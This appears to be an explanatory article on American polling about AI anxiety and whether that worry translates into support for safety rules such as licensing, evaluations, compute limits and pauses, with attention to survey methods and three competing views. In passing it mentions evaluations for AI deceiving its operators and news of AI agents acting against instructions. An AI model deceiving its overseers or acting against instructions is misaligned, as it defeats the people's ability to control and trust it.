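# Public Anxiety about AI and Support for Specific Safety Regulation

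## What AI anxiety and safety regulation mean in surveys

AI anxiety is the worry people report in surveys about artificial intelligence, either as a whole or in connection with a particular harm. Since 2023, shortly after ChatGPT brought AI into ordinary use, American pollsters have consistently found a great deal of this worry, along with large majorities who want the government to regulate AI. The worry may produce the demand for regulation, but worried people don't necessarily want the specific rules proposed by those who study the risks of advanced AI, such as licences for developers or limits on computing power, or want them enough to act on it.

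Broad support for AI regulation in a survey does not necessarily mean that the issue decides votes. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, found that 86% of American adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, while 9% opposed it. After the midterm elections five weeks later, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quoted Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI came last in post-election polling among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

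### General unease and named harms

Some survey questions ask about AI in general. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks people whether they feel more hopeful or more anxious about it. In its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 40% chose anxious, 27% chose hopeful and 26% felt both equally. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 53% expect more harm. Answers like these don't identify what a respondent is afraid of. One person may dislike chatbots on customer-service lines while another expects to lose a job.

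Other questions concern a specific harm. When Quinnipiac asked about the possibility that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 73% were concerned, twenty points more than the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. This gap doesn't show that Americans fear extinction more than everyday harm, because the two figures aren't directly comparable. The daily-life question made people choose between harm and good, whereas the survival figure combines the 38% who were "very concerned" with the 35% who were only "somewhat concerned," a much weaker answer.

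Survey items can also combine very different harms. Navigator finds majorities concerned about every danger on its list, then asks people for their top two. The most common choice, at 44%, covers cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Someone worried about telephone fraud and someone worried about losing control of a superhuman system give the same answer, though they may want quite different laws.

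Survey questions about the speed of AI development measure something close to general unease. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC held that view. A person can hold it out of fear, or because they feel that schools and employers need time to adjust.

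### What a safety measure would require

"Regulation" is as vague a word as "worry". In Navigator's survey, 66% of respondents want more of it, without specifying which rules. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll think it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, a goal that could be used to justify a licensing agency, a shutdown order or an outright ban. "Safety measure" is a narrower term for a rule aimed at the development or release of powerful AI systems. It excludes laws on fake images, layoffs or where companies may build data centres, though many people who ask for "more regulation" may have those in mind.

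Under licensing, a developer must give a regulator the evidence it demands and get the government's permission before building or releasing certain AI systems. New medicines reach the market this way. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for advanced models in 2023. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a more recent Senate draft that comes close to licensing. The draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI firms, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Under a blocking power, a model can go ahead unless an official objects, whereas a licence requires approval first. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a poll about the whole bill would mix opinions on safety with opinions on states' rights.

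A safety evaluation tests an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as helping someone build a weapon or deceiving its operators. The developer or an independent body may run the test. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, deliberately attack them to find failures, and reduce the serious risks they find. Testing does not prohibit anything unless a law attaches a consequence to a bad result. The "independent safety standards" in Quinnipiac's question imply such a consequence, since a company can fail to meet a standard.

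A compute limit applies to the computing power used to train a system, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. In its mild form, a developer takes on extra duties after passing a set amount. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then evaluate it. In its severe form, the limit is a ceiling. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published in 2025 would prohibit training runs above a fixed size. Regulators like computing power as a trigger because a company can estimate it before training, whereas nobody knows a model's abilities until afterward. Few people have reason to know what 10²⁵ operations amount to, which makes this the hardest of the measures to poll.

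A pause or ban would require developers to stop. The best-known pause proposal, an open letter issued in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, asked laboratories to halt the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu is much narrower than a pause. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, but would leave other models running, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Survey questions about a pause usually include a condition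 too. The 30% who chose the strictest of Quinnipiac's four options on the pace of development want companies to stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

### Three things "translate" can mean

Commentators often write that public anxiety "translates" into support for regulation. This can mean three different things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest claim linking AI anxiety to support for regulation is that both are high in the same population. Toplines, the overall percentages a poll reports before any breakdown by group, can establish this. A stronger claim is that people who worry support a given measure more than calmer people do. The strongest is that raising a person's worry causes their support to rise.

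The claim about toplines can be true while the claim about individuals is false. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people and finds that 70 are worried about AI and 80 support licensing.

| | Support licensing | Oppose licensing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Not worried | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Both totals are high, with 70 of 100 people worried and 80 supporting licensing. But 56 of the 70 worried people and 24 of the 30 calm people support it, which is 80% of each group, so knowing whether someone is worried doesn't help predict their view. With the same totals, 66 of the worried people and 14 of the calm people could support licensing instead. Support would then be 94% among the worried and 47% among the calm, a very strong link. A newspaper that reported only the totals would describe both surveys the same way.

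If 70 of 100 people are worried about AI and 80 support licensing, at least 50 must be both. So at least 71% of the worried support licensing, even if all 30 of the others do too, in which case the worried are less likely to support it. A finding that most worried people favour a rule therefore shows little about the link between worry and support without the figure for everyone else. Navigator reports a similar figure: 57% of people who love AI want more regulation, nine points below the public as a whole.

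Even if individuals who worry more about AI are also more likely to support regulating it, the worry may not cause the support. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that distrust could make people both more worried about AI and more supportive of rules for the companies, even if worry itself has no effect on support. The influence could also run the other way, since hearing that Congress wants to license AI like a medicine may suggest that AI is dangerous. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change how worried people are, which in practice means showing an alarming message to a randomly chosen half of the sample and comparing the halves. When support is already near 86%, few people remain to be persuaded, so a null result may only mean that support had little room to rise.

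### The survey tools and their weak points

Survey results depend on who answers. A probability sample is drawn at random from nearly the whole population. Gallup (2026), for instance, dials random telephone numbers. A probability panel is a standing group recruited at random. Pew Research Center, for example, writes to random home addresses and invites people to take surveys regularly. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up on their own, often for small rewards. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* describes the usual correction, which is to select a balanced set of respondents from the panel and then weight their answers so that the sample matches the country on gender, age, race, education, region and past vote.

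Weighting corrects only for the traits it includes. People who answer online surveys for rewards may well be more comfortable with software than others of the same age and education, which would bias a poll about AI. Some of them also answer carelessly. When Pew's methodologists asked an opt-in sample whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of the adults under 30 said yes. Such errors distort small percentages most. On broad questions, the methods can agree closely. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in a February survey, and YouGov found the same percentage on its opt-in panel in July.

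The margin of error is the range within which chance alone could plausibly have moved a result. For a simple random sample of n people and a share p, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 2.8 points with 1,200 people and p at one half. Gallup reports 4 points for a sample of that size because weighting some respondents more than others reduces precision. Its 1,200 interviews are about as precise as a simple random sample of 600. Opt-in polls don't select respondents at random, so the formula isn't justified for them. Some publish a "credibility interval" instead, which depends on assumptions about how well the weighting worked. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) gives a credibility interval of 2.9 points for 1,100 likely voters, about what the simple formula gives without adjusting for weighting.

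Comparing groups requires a far larger sample than estimating an overall result. If a poll contains 300 worried and 300 calm respondents, each group's figure has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, and the gap between them has a margin of 8. A real but modest link between worry and support can easily go undetected in a sample large enough for a headline figure. The margin of error covers only random sampling error, and Gallup warns that question wording can add more.

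One such error is acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever statement they are shown. In an American experiment that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1981, nearly six in ten people agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and nearly six in ten of a comparable group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. Questions that ask for a reaction to a single sensible-sounding safety rule encourage the same habit. Acquiescence can also create a false correlation between worry and support for regulation, since a person who agrees with both "I am worried about AI" and "the government should license AI" may do so only out of a tendency to agree.

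The standard way to keep respondents from agreeing with everything is to make them choose between stated alternatives. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten voters preferred careful development that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. However, the pollster writes both alternatives, and it is hard to oppose "careful" development. A stricter test would ask whether respondents support a specific rule even if it meant higher prices or a Chinese lead in AI.

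Conjoint experiments measure several trade-offs at once. Respondents see several pairs of policy proposals and choose one from each pair. A computer picks the proposals' features at random, such as who runs the tests, how long approval takes and whether China signs up. If proposals with independent testing win 58% of the time and proposals without it win 46%, then independent testing raises a proposal's chance of winning by 12 points, averaged over the other features. Because the features vary at random, the gap can be attributed to independent testing. Respondents must choose even when they care about neither proposal, so a conjoint shows which features people prefer but very little about whether they would act to support them. A 12-point average may also conceal one group that likes the feature a great deal and another that dislikes it.

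Studies of individuals usually report a standardised coefficient instead. This is the predicted change in an outcome, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay fixed. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.) Suppose each extra point on a worry scale goes with 0.37 extra points of support, and the standard deviations are 0.9 for worry and 1.1 for support. The standardised coefficient is 0.37 × 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.30. If worry is the only predictor, it accounts for the square of that, 9% of the variation in support. Standardising lets a reader compare worry with, say, trust in government on one scale. But the coefficient shrinks when nearly everybody gives the same answer or when a study measures worry with a single crude question. A one-off survey also can't establish whether worry influences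 support or support influences worry.

Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues, not what they think about it, and question format can affect its measurement more than anything else. Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words; in July 2026 fewer than 1% named the advance of computers or technology. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) offers a list, on which 1% chose AI as the biggest issue and 4% put it first or second. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1% of battleground-district voters chose AI when asked in May for a single top priority. Five months later, Navigator let a national sample choose five priorities each, and 21% included AI. Some of that jump is a real rise in attention, since Navigator's top-five figure had been 7% the previous December,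 but people are also much more likely to include an issue among five choices than to make it their only one. Lists can also miss concern about AI, because a lorry driver who expects to lose work to self-driving trucks may reasonably tick "jobs and the economy", which the pollster will not record as interest in AI.

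## Three answers to the question

There are three main answers to whether worry about AI leads people to support safety measures. On the demand view, people who think a technology is dangerous want somebody to control it, so worry about AI produces support for safety measures. On the shallow-support view, people approve of almost any safeguard a pollster describes, but few have a firm opinion about it or care enough to make lawmakers act. On the grievance view, people are deeply worried about AI, but their worry is about jobs, children, electricity bills and technology companies they distrust, so they mostly want policies other than safety measures.

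### Worry as a source of demand

The demand view comes from the psychology of risk. In the late 1970s researchers began asking people to rate hazards as different as nuclear power, pesticides and bicycles. Participants judged how risky each one was, how far society should reduce the risk, and whether it had qualities such as being voluntary, familiar or potentially catastrophic. Many of these qualities were correlated, and statistical analysis reduced them to two main dimensions: how much dread a hazard evokes and how poorly people understand it. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a paper from the early 1980s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that dread mattered most. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted. Experts, by contrast, judged risk mainly by expected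 annual deaths. Advanced AI has the qualities that make the public, though not necessarily experts, want strict rules before many people have died.

The same research suggests when demand for regulation might jump. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, yet it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and higher building costs. Slovic and colleagues explain this by treating an accident as a signal. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, but a reactor that fails in an unexpected way suggests that its operators don't understand it. The researchers asked 78 students how strong a warning an accident with one or two deaths would be for each of 30 hazards. The answers had a correlation of 0.92 with a combination of the dread and poor-understanding scores. By this reasoning, a small but revealing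 AI failure could raise demand for safety regulation more than a large accident of a familiar kind.

These findings compare hazards, but the question here is whether people who worry about AI want more control of it than people who don't. Slovic and colleagues made both kinds of comparison with the same 95 laypeople. Across 30 hazards, the average perceived risk and the average desire to reduce it had a correlation of 0.81. Across individuals, taking one hazard at a time, the correlation averaged 0.43, so perceived risk accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in how much people wanted the risk reduced. Part of the drop comes from careless answers and from people using the scales differently, errors that averaging hides. Even so, the link held for nearly every hazard. It is also an easy link to find, because someone who thinks a hazard is very risky will almost automatically want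 the risk reduced, whereas wanting a particular rule, such as a licence, takes a further step.

In climate research, worry predicts support for actual policies. A nationally representative American survey found that specific emotions predicted support for global warming policy better than demographic traits or cultural outlook, with worry, interest and hope among the strongest predictors. But the kind of fear may matter. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* reports that people who felt more fearful supported climate policy more (a standardised coefficient of 0.20), while those who felt more dread supported it less (−0.24). If dread means hopelessness, alarming people about AI could backfire. This evidence is weak, though. The study measured the emotions about 420 people were feeling at the time, whatever the cause, and these explained about 5% of the variation in support. Fear and dread also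 overlap so much that a regression can easily give them opposite signs by chance.

People may also need to believe that existing rules fall short before worry makes them want new ones. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) mapped the statistical dependencies among survey answers and found that support for legal requirements was linked to other answers largely through judgements of whether current policy, including EU regulation, was adequate. People who feared that AI could become uncontrollable tended to think regulation was insufficient. This could explain why some people are worried but don't want the law to change. But "current rules don't go far enough" and "there should be legal rules" are nearly the same opinion, so a strong link between them does little to explain why people hold either.

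The political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) make the fullest academic case for the demand view in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. From an experiment in seven countries, they argue that people's preferences about AI rules depend mainly on how risky, unpredictable and personally consequential they think the technology is, not on whether they lean left or right. They reject the idea that these attitudes are "diffuse or fragmented" and compare them to opinion on nuclear energy, which shifts with perceived risk and major events. If they are right, opinion on AI will keep changing as people experience its effects.

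Lundgren and Tallberg also describe a "misalignment" between governments and citizens. They consider American policy, which stresses innovation and leadership by companies, the furthest from what people, including Americans, want. They expect governments that continue in this way to meet growing resistance and find their rules harder to sustain. However, their respondents chose between broad aims such as safety and innovation, and a person can put safety first without having an opinion on licences or compute limits.

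The AI Policy Institute, an American research group that polls voters about AI, holds a more directly political version of the demand view. The institute says that AI policy "must reflect the will of the people", and its executive director, Daniel Colson, also founded and runs a lobbying organisation, the AI Policy Network. In the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight stays above half in all eight wordings tested, which the institute takes as proof that the opinion is real. The institute argues that voters want AI to go ahead under binding rules and favour a ban only when the alternative is no rules. It likewise interprets opposition to local data centres as opposition to data centres without rules. If so, a legislator could win over many opponents of AI by passing safety requirements.

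### Broad support with little behind it

A poll can find majority support for a policy even when many of the supporters have never thought about it. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) showed how often this happens. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by flipping a coin. If everyone either had a fixed opinion or answered at random, this would mean that only 30% had a fixed opinion, since half of the other 70% would match their earlier answer by luck.

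Converse used the third interview to test whether people had simply changed their minds. If opinions had drifted, a person's 1958 answer should have predicted the 1960 answer better than the 1956 answer did, but the two predicted it equally well. The most plausible explanation is that a "hard core" held unchanging views and everyone else answered at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private companies should provide things like housing and electrical power. It fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who really had changed their minds. Later critics, including the political scientist Christopher Achen in 1975, blamed vague questions for much of the instability. Converse had anticipated this objection. He found that answers to the same questions were much steadier among people who had brought up the subject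 unprompted elsewhere in the interview, so the questions worked well enough for those who cared about it.

Someone may answer a question about limits on AI compute without ever having heard of them, and "will never think about [them] again except when being interviewed," as Converse wrote of the housing and power question. But random answers split evenly, so they can't explain the 86% support that Quinnipiac found for independent safety standards. The shallow-support view therefore also has to explain why uninformed people lean the same way. Two possible reasons are acquiescence and the appeal of the word "safety."

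When opinion is this lopsided, it is also harder to show that people's answers are steady. If everyone independently had an 86% chance of saying yes each time they were asked, 76% would still give the same answer twice. To show that Americans have real opinions about safety standards, researchers would have to interview the same people again and find that considerably more than 76% repeated their answers. A stable overall percentage wouldn't be enough, because it stays the same when equal numbers of people switch in each direction.

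Converse's results are also consistent with the other two views. People gave steadier answers to questions about jobs than to questions about foreign aid, and he concluded that opinions become less stable as their subject becomes more remote. That fits the grievance view, because a layoff is much closer to most people's lives than an AI training run. People who were already concerned about an issue also gave steadier answers, which fits the demand view, at least for those who worry about AI enough to raise it themselves.

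Even firm opinions can fail to influence the law. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which matter greatly to managers but which most voters ignore. In the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper concludes that the more the public cares about an issue, the less power business has over its rules. When few people are watching, legislators turn to those who know the subject, who usually work for the companies concerned. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, explains that managers' most basic advantage is knowing more than policymakers. Managers also have better lobbyists and the habitual deference of legislators, which Culpepper considers more important than campaign donations.

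This argument also applies to AI. Few members of Congress can judge whether a safety test would catch a dangerous model, and the people best able to tell them often work for the companies whose models would have to pass it. If voters are unlikely to punish politicians for a weak bill, the companies' preferred version has a good chance of passing even when 80% of voters would favour a strict one. Politicians who see the polls on regulation also see that only 1% named AI as driving their vote, so they have little reason to oppose the industry.

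*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes how business can lose this advantage. The public can attend to only a few issues at a time, and less powerful groups can win by drawing press coverage to theirs. Populist politics makes that easier, because expertise that once earned executives a private hearing can now mark them as members of a distrusted elite. Large firms also often disagree among themselves, so governments can play them off against each other. Swiss voters approved limits on executive pay over the opposition of organised business. But public attention doesn't guarantee that regulators will win. Swiss voters rejected an inheritance tax after business associations persuaded many of them that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms. AI companies could similarly argue that safety rules would hand the lead to China.

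The shallow-support view combines two independent arguments, neither of which was originally about AI. Converse doubts that many people have an opinion at all, while Culpepper's argument holds even if every supporter of licensing is sincere and well informed. Evidence that people give consistent answers about AI would therefore count against Converse's account but not Culpepper's.

### Worry that leads to other policies

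Holders of the grievance view accept that people are anxious and that their anxiety could move governments, but they think it is usually not about the danger that safety measures address. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that most people see AI as one of several social, technological and economic forces making life more pressured and less secure, rather than as a separate problem. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for rules against catastrophic AI risks, so this is a warning from a supporter of safety measures that appeals to the public shouldn't start with those risks.

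In a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), poorer respondents and women were more worried about AI than others. Across the survey, 42% of people believed that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed that they do. Other research has found that poorer people also trust institutions less and are more likely to feel that the system works against them. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this distrust is connected to the worry about AI, because well-off people see AI as part of a system that serves them, while others see it as one more thing that happens to them. This is plausible, but they inferred the connection from the two patterns and didn't test it.

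Trippenbach and colleagues also give psychological reasons why worry settles on everyday harms. People engage more easily with information they can relate to themselves, and they judge a danger by how readily an example comes to mind. A parent can picture a child growing attached to a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. People also avoid thinking about their own deaths and underestimate exponential growth. In the researchers' own test of campaign messages, extinction did worst of six themes. They concede that they lack direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did alarm the public, which they explain by saying that its audience knew the images of Hiroshima and often remembered bombed cities, so the threat wasn't abstract to them.

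Trippenbach and colleagues draw some behavioural evidence from Google searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and international summits of 2023, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported that a sixteen-year-old, Adam Raine, had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. This story apparently raised interest in regulation more than years of warnings about extinction had. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search figures are volatile and that a rise in searches may not lead to lasting political activity.

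Someone who fears for a child will probably want age limits for chatbots, and someone who fears for a job may want retraining or restrictions on layoffs. Neither needs a view on whether the government should license large models. In a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center, reported by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), nearly two-thirds of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The same article described anxiety about the job market and protests by people who fear that data centres will raise energy costs. Some of the respondents might be satisfied by a cap on electricity prices alone.

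The grievance view conflicts with the AI Policy Institute's account of data centres. In the institute's poll, support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. But the safeguards included worker retraining as well as safety and security requirements, so people worried only about jobs had a reason to switch too. The question also didn't include lower electricity bills, and we can't tell which protection changed people's minds.

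Trippenbach and colleagues still hope that everyday worries can lead to safety measures. They point out that clean air, wildlife and energy were separate causes before they merged into "the environment", and argue that pressure over jobs, children and mental health could likewise create a general "policy demand" for AI rules. A campaign about chatbots and suicide might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers. They present this as a possibility that campaigners would have to work for. The campaign might instead stop at parental controls, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new power over advanced models.

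Their focus group results fit the grievance view less well. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Strong worry may therefore lead to no policy demand. If that is common, many people with real grievances about AI will act just as Culpepper would expect inattentive people to act.

### Where the answers part

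The three views make different predictions about several questions that researchers can investigate.

| Question | Demand view | Shallow-support view | Grievance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do worried people back named safety measures more than calm people do? | Yes, clearly, even among people with the same politics | Only slightly, once questions prevent habitual agreement | Mainly those who fear losing control of AI; others prefer rules on jobs, children or bills |
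| Does support survive an objection or a cost? | It falls but remains a majority | It swings with the wording | It holds if the rule protects something people already fear losing |
| Do individuals give the same answer a year or two later? | Yes, worried people especially | Many switch sides while the totals barely move | Yes on jobs and children, less often on compute limits |
| Do messages about AI's dangers raise support for safety measures? | Yes, if people come to see AI as riskier | Briefly, if at all | Messages about everyday harms work better, mostly for remedies to those harms |
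| What follows a serious AI incident? | Lasting demand for strict rules | A burst of attention that fades | A strong reaction if people can picture themselves or their families as victims |
| What do voters and lawmakers do? | Voters increasingly resist governments that put innovation first | Voters look elsewhere and companies shape the rules | People organise against data centres, harmful chatbots and layoffs |

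More than one of the three answers can be right, since they may describe different people or different rules. A voter might firmly want an off switch for dangerous systems, make up an opinion about compute limits on the spot, and go to a public meeting only if it were about a data centre.

Some common findings fit all three views. Each view predicts large majorities for "more regulation", and each can also explain why AI ranks low among voters' priorities. On the shallow-support view, voters are indifferent to AI; on the grievance view, their worry about it is recorded under jobs or bills; and on the demand view, the public hasn't yet experienced an AI accident like Three Mile Island. The views are easier to tell apart when people have to give something up for a safety measure, or when a ballot offers them a choice about one of the harms they say they fear.

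## What people are worried about

On the grievance view, Americans worry much more about jobs, children, bills and technology companies than about the dangers that safety measures address. Pollsters have asked about enough separate harms to check this, and they have repeated a few questions since 2023, so we can also see whether worry is growing and which kinds.

### Worry since 2023

Whether Americans are more worried than in 2023 depends on the survey question. In Pew's surveys, the share who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% in summer 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026, as McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

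YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race shows a different trend. When YouGov (2023) first asked it, in April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. Concern fell to 36% at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*, and was back at 45% when YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens this spring. Whether an article reports a steep rise or no change therefore depends on whether it starts the series in 2024 or 2023.

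| Share of Americans who… | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (McClain and Park) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| are concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (Apr), 43% (Nov) | 36% (Nov–Dec) | 37% (Mar), 43% (June) | 45% (Mar–Apr) |
| expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | 44% (Apr) | 55% (Mar), 53% (Sept) |
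| expect AI to mean fewer jobs within 20 years (McClain and Park) | – | 64% | – | 71% |
| expect AI to reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | 56% | 70% |

The overall share of people who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed flat, but the share has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Pew also offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% choose. The question doesn't measure how strong people's concern is, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is much more concerned now would give the same answer both times.

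In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose 11 points in less than a year. The question has no middle answer. Over the same period, the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%. The polls interviewed different people, so we can't tell whose answers changed, but the simplest explanation is that many undecided people made up their minds and most of them chose harm.

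Worry about jobs has grown most clearly, rising 7 points in two years in Pew's surveys and 14 points in eleven months in Quinnipiac's. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. In March 2026, 30% of employed Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, and 48% were not concerned at all. For many people, then, the worry is about the country or their children rather than their own jobs.

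Many people are uneasy about the pace of AI, though the share varies between polls. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a poll of 1,502 registered voters that month, only half thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The second poll was commissioned by a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The organisation had no obvious reason to want a low figure, so the gap between the polls is more likely due to differences in wording or in who answered than to bias.

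### Fearing extinction and expecting it

Several polls have measured what looks like the same fear, and Quinnipiac's figure is the highest, with 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). YouGov's figure in the spring was 45%. In May and June, The Argument, an American magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction from AI was likely, and 27% said yes (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

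One reason for the spread is that concern and likelihood are different judgements. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% should call it unlikely but may still be very concerned, just as people buy fire insurance for houses they don't expect to burn down. The question "How concerned are you about the possibility?" is also ambiguous. Some respondents take it to mean how much they worry, given how likely they think the event is. Others take it to mean how bad the event would be, so they may report high concern about human extinction even if they think it very unlikely.

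People can also expect a disaster without being concerned about it. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to cause it, but only 42% were concerned about that, perhaps because nobody can do anything about it. For AI the two figures were almost the same, 44% and 46%. The gap between Jain's 27% and YouGov's 45% therefore can't be due only to the difference between expecting extinction and fearing it. "Somewhat likely" is also a weaker claim than "likely", so it includes people who merely think extinction is possible.

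The verb in the question matters too. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and someone can believe that while still being sure humans would survive. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race. In a Monmouth University poll in early 2023, 55% of Americans said AI could eventually pose an existential threat, up from 44% in 2015. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, suspects that Monmouth's definition of AI, which mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves", made the answers more pessimistic.

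How the polls handled undecided people explains a smaller part of the gap. In YouGov's online survey, 18% chose "not sure", while only 2% of Quinnipiac's telephone respondents gave no answer. If YouGov's undecided respondents had split like the rest, its 45% would have been 55%. Most of the remaining 18 points probably come from wording, and some from timing, since Quinnipiac interviewed people after a run of news about AI agents acting against instructions.

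Naming a danger can itself produce concern. In April 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, and 43% were. Later in the same interview, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 46% about AI ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned about its end. The same thing may have happened in 2026. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of people surveyed in February and March were concerned that some technology would end the human race. A few weeks later, the share concerned about AI alone was a few points higher. The difference is within the margin of error, but concern about any technology should be at least as common as concern about AI alone. Pollsters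 who name a harm and ask for a reaction will therefore find more worry than people would have mentioned on their own.

YouGov found that 46% of people were concerned about extinction by AI in both of its polls, so the result was not an artefact of question order. The first poll asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in development before asking about extinction. The second dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question to the end and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did.

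### The harms people rank highest

YouGov's spring 2026 survey asked about fifteen other harms, showing each person a random ten. It used the same answer options throughout, so readers can compare the harms within a single poll.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 80% |
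| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Fewer face-to-face social interactions | 47% | 78% |
| Concentration of power in technology companies | 46% | 74% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Worse mental health problems | 43% | 72% |
| Criminal activities | 39% | 69% |

In a separate question about extinction, 18% were very concerned, less than half the figure for any harm in this table. Company power, jobs and weapons, in the middle rows, are effectively tied, because about 730 people answered on each harm, which gives a margin of error of between 4 and 5 points. The right-hand column varies even less, because people readily say they are "somewhat concerned" about nearly anything unpleasant.

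Other rankings agree more on the top worries than on where job loss belongs. In an October 2025 American study by Clearer Thinking, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among sixteen worries, and the possible suffering of AI systems ranked far below the rest. In a 2026 survey by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, job loss and the loss of independent thinking came first, with more than half of Americans fearing each, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. The rank of job loss depends partly on which other worries a survey includes.

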